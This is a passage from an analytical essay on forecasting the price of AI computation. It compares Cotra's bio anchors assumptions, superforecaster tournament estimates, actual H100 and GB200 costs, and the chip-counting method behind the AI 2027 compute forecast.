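|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 years (Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025) | 41% | 32× | 5,800× |
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 32% | 16× | 1,000× |
| 3.5 years (the decade before Cotra's forecast) | 22% | 7× | 140× |
| 4.1 years (forecasting tournament) | 18% | 5× | 70× |

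One reply to Barnett was that AI developers don't buy average computation. Specialised chips, faster networks and shorter number formats could make the price of AI computation fall faster than the price of computation in general, perhaps for ten years but not permanently. Another was that the interconnect between chips had been the bottleneck in training the large language model GPT-NeoX-20B, so peak speeds might not reflect improvements that matter in practice.

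Measurements since then support the replies. The price-performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit precision has grown about 41% a year, faster than Cotra assumed. But several of the gains behind this trend can't be repeated, so Barnett could still be right about the decades after 2030.

A commenter in the same discussion raised a different objection, suggesting that much of the past fall in price happened only because the industry spent a growing share of the world's output on chip factories. If factory costs double every 4 years and the world economy every 25, that share can't rise forever. Holding it constant would slow the growth in factory spending by a factor of about six. If this spending drove the whole trend, the halving time would lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20.

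Thompson and Spanuth found that factory costs grew more slowly, by 11% to 13% a year. At that rate, the factor is about four and the halving time is 14 years. Even this estimate is probably too pessimistic, because much of the recent progress in AI chips came from better designs rather than larger factories. But the argument shows how much a price trend could change if the spending behind it stopped growing.

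### The tournament forecasts

Hadshar calculated the 4.1-year halving time from forecasts made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted the lowest price of a given computing speed in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The calculation uses their median answers for 2024 and 2050.

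The tournament's question, unlike Cotra's, was about the retail price of a widely used processor at launch, so forecasters had no reason to include savings specific to machine learning. Hadshar attributes most of the disagreement about the longer run to new technologies such as optical computing, which Cotra thought more likely to lower prices than the forecasters did.

Two of the teams' arguments for slow progress link the price of computation to spending. One is that a global economic decline could slow technical advances, and the other is that demand for more efficient chips might be weak. Both imply a negative η, meaning that less spending leads to higher prices later.

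The tournament's separate forecast for spending was also far lower than Cotra's. Its superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the cost of such runs to double every 8.4 years. Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. Over 15 years, spending would grow 100-fold in Cotra's forecast and 3.5-fold in the tournament's.

If all buyers' spending differed by the same ratio and η were −0.2, Cotra's faster spending growth would by itself roughly halve the price of computation by 2040. The two price forecasts differ by about a factor of five over those 15 years, so a modest link between spending and price could explain a good part of the disagreement.

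When Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed by the slower fall in prices. The model treats the two as independent. But if weak spending also slows the fall in prices, a forecaster who comes to expect more spending should also expect somewhat lower long-run prices.

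### Comparing the forecasts with actual prices

Cotra originally expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and in 2022 raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. Only part of the increase came from better hardware. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip behind the first estimate. Cotra also replaced public rental prices with the lower prices that large companies pay, which added another factor of two to three, and raised the assumed utilisation from a third to about half. At the midpoint of each range, the three changes multiply to 9.4, close to the 9.5-fold revision.

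The tournament's median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17, which differs from Cotra's revised figure by a factor of 5.4. Hadshar says that large buyers' discounts would explain most of this gap, but discounts that cut the price by a factor of two to three would leave a factor of about two to three unexplained.

Hadshar compared both forecasts with a 2023 Epoch AI estimate and concluded that the forecasts were already too low. That conclusion depends heavily on the utilisation assumed and the costs included. An H100 bought for $30,000 and run at full speed for four years does deliver 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, but at Cotra's 50% utilisation it delivers half that. Including the cost of the server, building and electricity lowers the figure further.

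The table puts recent prices on Cotra's basis, with 50% utilisation throughout:

| Computation bought | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| H100 at its owner's full cost, $1.47 an hour | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| GB200 at its owner's full cost, $1.86 an hour, 16 bits | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| GB200 at the same cost, 8 bits | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| H100 on a one-year contract, October 2025, $1.70 an hour | 1.0 × 10^18 |
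| H100 rental, August 2026, about $3 an hour | 0.6 × 10^18 |

Cotra counted in 2020 dollars, which were worth about a quarter more than 2025 dollars. Adjusting for that raises the GB200's 16-bit figure to about 3.0 × 10^18. For a large company with the newest chips, Cotra's forecast was therefore slightly too optimistic at 16 bits and too pessimistic at 8 bits. For a customer who rented H100s in summer 2026, it was too optimistic by a factor of five. The difference came from a shortage and from the kind of contract each buyer had, which a single price trend can't capture.

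The tournament's figure is based only on the price of the chip. On that basis, an H100 delivers 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation, so the forecast was too low by a factor of at least two.

Errors in the price of computation had little effect on Cotra's overall result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that Cotra was "pretty close" on spending and on FLOP per dollar. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which made training about 200% more efficient each year instead of the forecast 30%. Over five years, that error compounds to about 65-fold, while using 32% instead of 41% for annual growth in price-performance makes a difference of only 1.4-fold.

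The success of Cotra's price forecast is weaker evidence for η = 0 than it seems. Cotra also predicted the growth in spending fairly well, so the result doesn't show what would have happened to prices if spending had grown much faster or slower than expected.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

Dean takes a different approach in the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast starts from how much silicon the industry can turn into AI chips:

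computation = silicon area × speed per unit of area × share of chips × time in use

In practice, utilisation also enters the calculation. The share is the part of the world's chips that one developer controls.

Dean used Nvidia's product plans to estimate the growth in speed per unit of area. The expected 16-bit speed rises sixfold from the H100 to Rubin, but Rubin also has 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per square millimetre therefore grows by a factor of about 2.5 in three years, or 1.35 per year.

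Dean based the forecast for growth in chip area on whichever input was scarcest. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so there was plenty of room to make more silicon, but packaging and high-bandwidth memory were scarcer. Dean expected suppliers to double their capacity for both each year, but also expected each new generation to be about 1.2 times as hard to make, which leaves growth in area of 1.65 times a year. After 2027, Dean expected silicon itself to become the limit and growth in area to slow to about 1.25 times a year.

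The table shows the main results. The fifth row is not part of the forecast and multiplies cost by speed per unit of area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output, in H100-equivalents | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
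| Implied cost per H100-sized area | $33,000 | $36,000 | $31,000 | $33,000 | $36,000 |
| AI data-centre spending | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1,000B |

Profit margins do not appear in the first three rows. If Nvidia raised its gross margin from 75% to 80% while its costs stayed the same, its prices would rise by 25%. A forecaster who starts from dollars would then have to predict 20% less computation or 25% more spending, but one who counts chips would change nothing, because the factories would still produce the same number.

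Forecasting from supply limits has an advantage during a shortage. In 2026, prices rose mainly because suppliers couldn't make enough memory or connect enough power, so a forecaster with good information about those limits didn't need to predict the price. Dean was right that memory would be a bottleneck.

When Dean's forecast calculates a cost, it again assumes that spending does not affect the price of silicon. The cost per unit of area stays between $31,000 and $36,000 while spending grows ninefold, so all of the fall in the cost of computation comes from faster silicon. In effect, the forecast sets η to zero for everything except the quantity that suppliers can make.

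If scarcity raised chip prices by 50% in 2027, the bill would rise from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion for the same number of chips. The method can't show whether buyers would pay that much. If they wouldn't, suppliers would expand less, and the production forecast would be wrong too.

The growth rate of production includes an implicit forecast of spending, because TSMC and the memory makers decide how many production lines to build based on expected orders. A forecaster comparing a boom with a slump therefore has to choose a different rate for each. That requires knowing how strongly suppliers respond to changes in spending, which also determines η.

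The forecaster also has to predict what share of the chips one developer gets. Dean expects the leading company's share to grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, almost as fast as silicon production, and to reach about 20% in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate, the company would have every AI chip in the world by 2031. The share depends heavily on the company's budget, because a developer gets more of the chips by paying more than others.

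Dean's forecast that the leading company would spend $30 billion to $40 billion on computation in 2026 was about right. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter and that this spending grows fourfold a year, which implies a total of about $36 billion for 2026. These figures don't confirm the forecast that the money would buy the use of 4 million H100-equivalents, which would require each to cost only about $1 an hour.

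Silicon area is also a poor measure of computation when memory limits the work. The method counts an H200 as equal to an H100, although customers pay more than twice as much to rent the H200.

### When spending stops growing

The two methods give similar answers for the current boom but can diverge afterwards. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the speed of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year, as they go from some 24,000 A100s for GPT-4 in 2022 to 400,000 or more Blackwell chips at one site in 2026. It forecasts that growth will fall to 1.4-fold a year once funding stops rising, because only price-performance would still improve.

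One reply in the discussion proposed counting chips instead. During the boom, speed per unit of area grows 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold and the share of chips 1.5-fold, which together give 3.3-fold annual growth. After the boom, the share stops growing, but production might still grow 1.3-fold a year and speed per unit of area 1.2-fold, which together give 1.56-fold. Over 20 years, the difference between growing 1.56-fold and 1.4-fold a year compounds to a factor of nearly nine.

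Falling margins could explain part of the gap. When demand weakens, sellers have to accept lower profits, so the same budget buys more chips. The original poster replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would multiply the computation per dollar by 2.5, a gain that growth of 1.4-fold a year would produce in less than three years.

The two sides came closer by changing the assumption about investment. If spending grows by 10% a year instead of staying flat, the dollar method gives growth of 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54-fold a year, almost the same as counting chips. Somebody has to pay for production that grows by 30% a year, even if each chip becomes cheaper.

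Another participant expected price-performance to almost stop improving if spending on chips stopped growing, because research budgets would stop growing too. The Jones equation implies a milder slowdown. With the values used earlier, price-performance would grow by about 23% a year after a decade of flat spending, instead of 41%. A forecast that kept the old trend after spending levelled off would overestimate how much computation each dollar buys.
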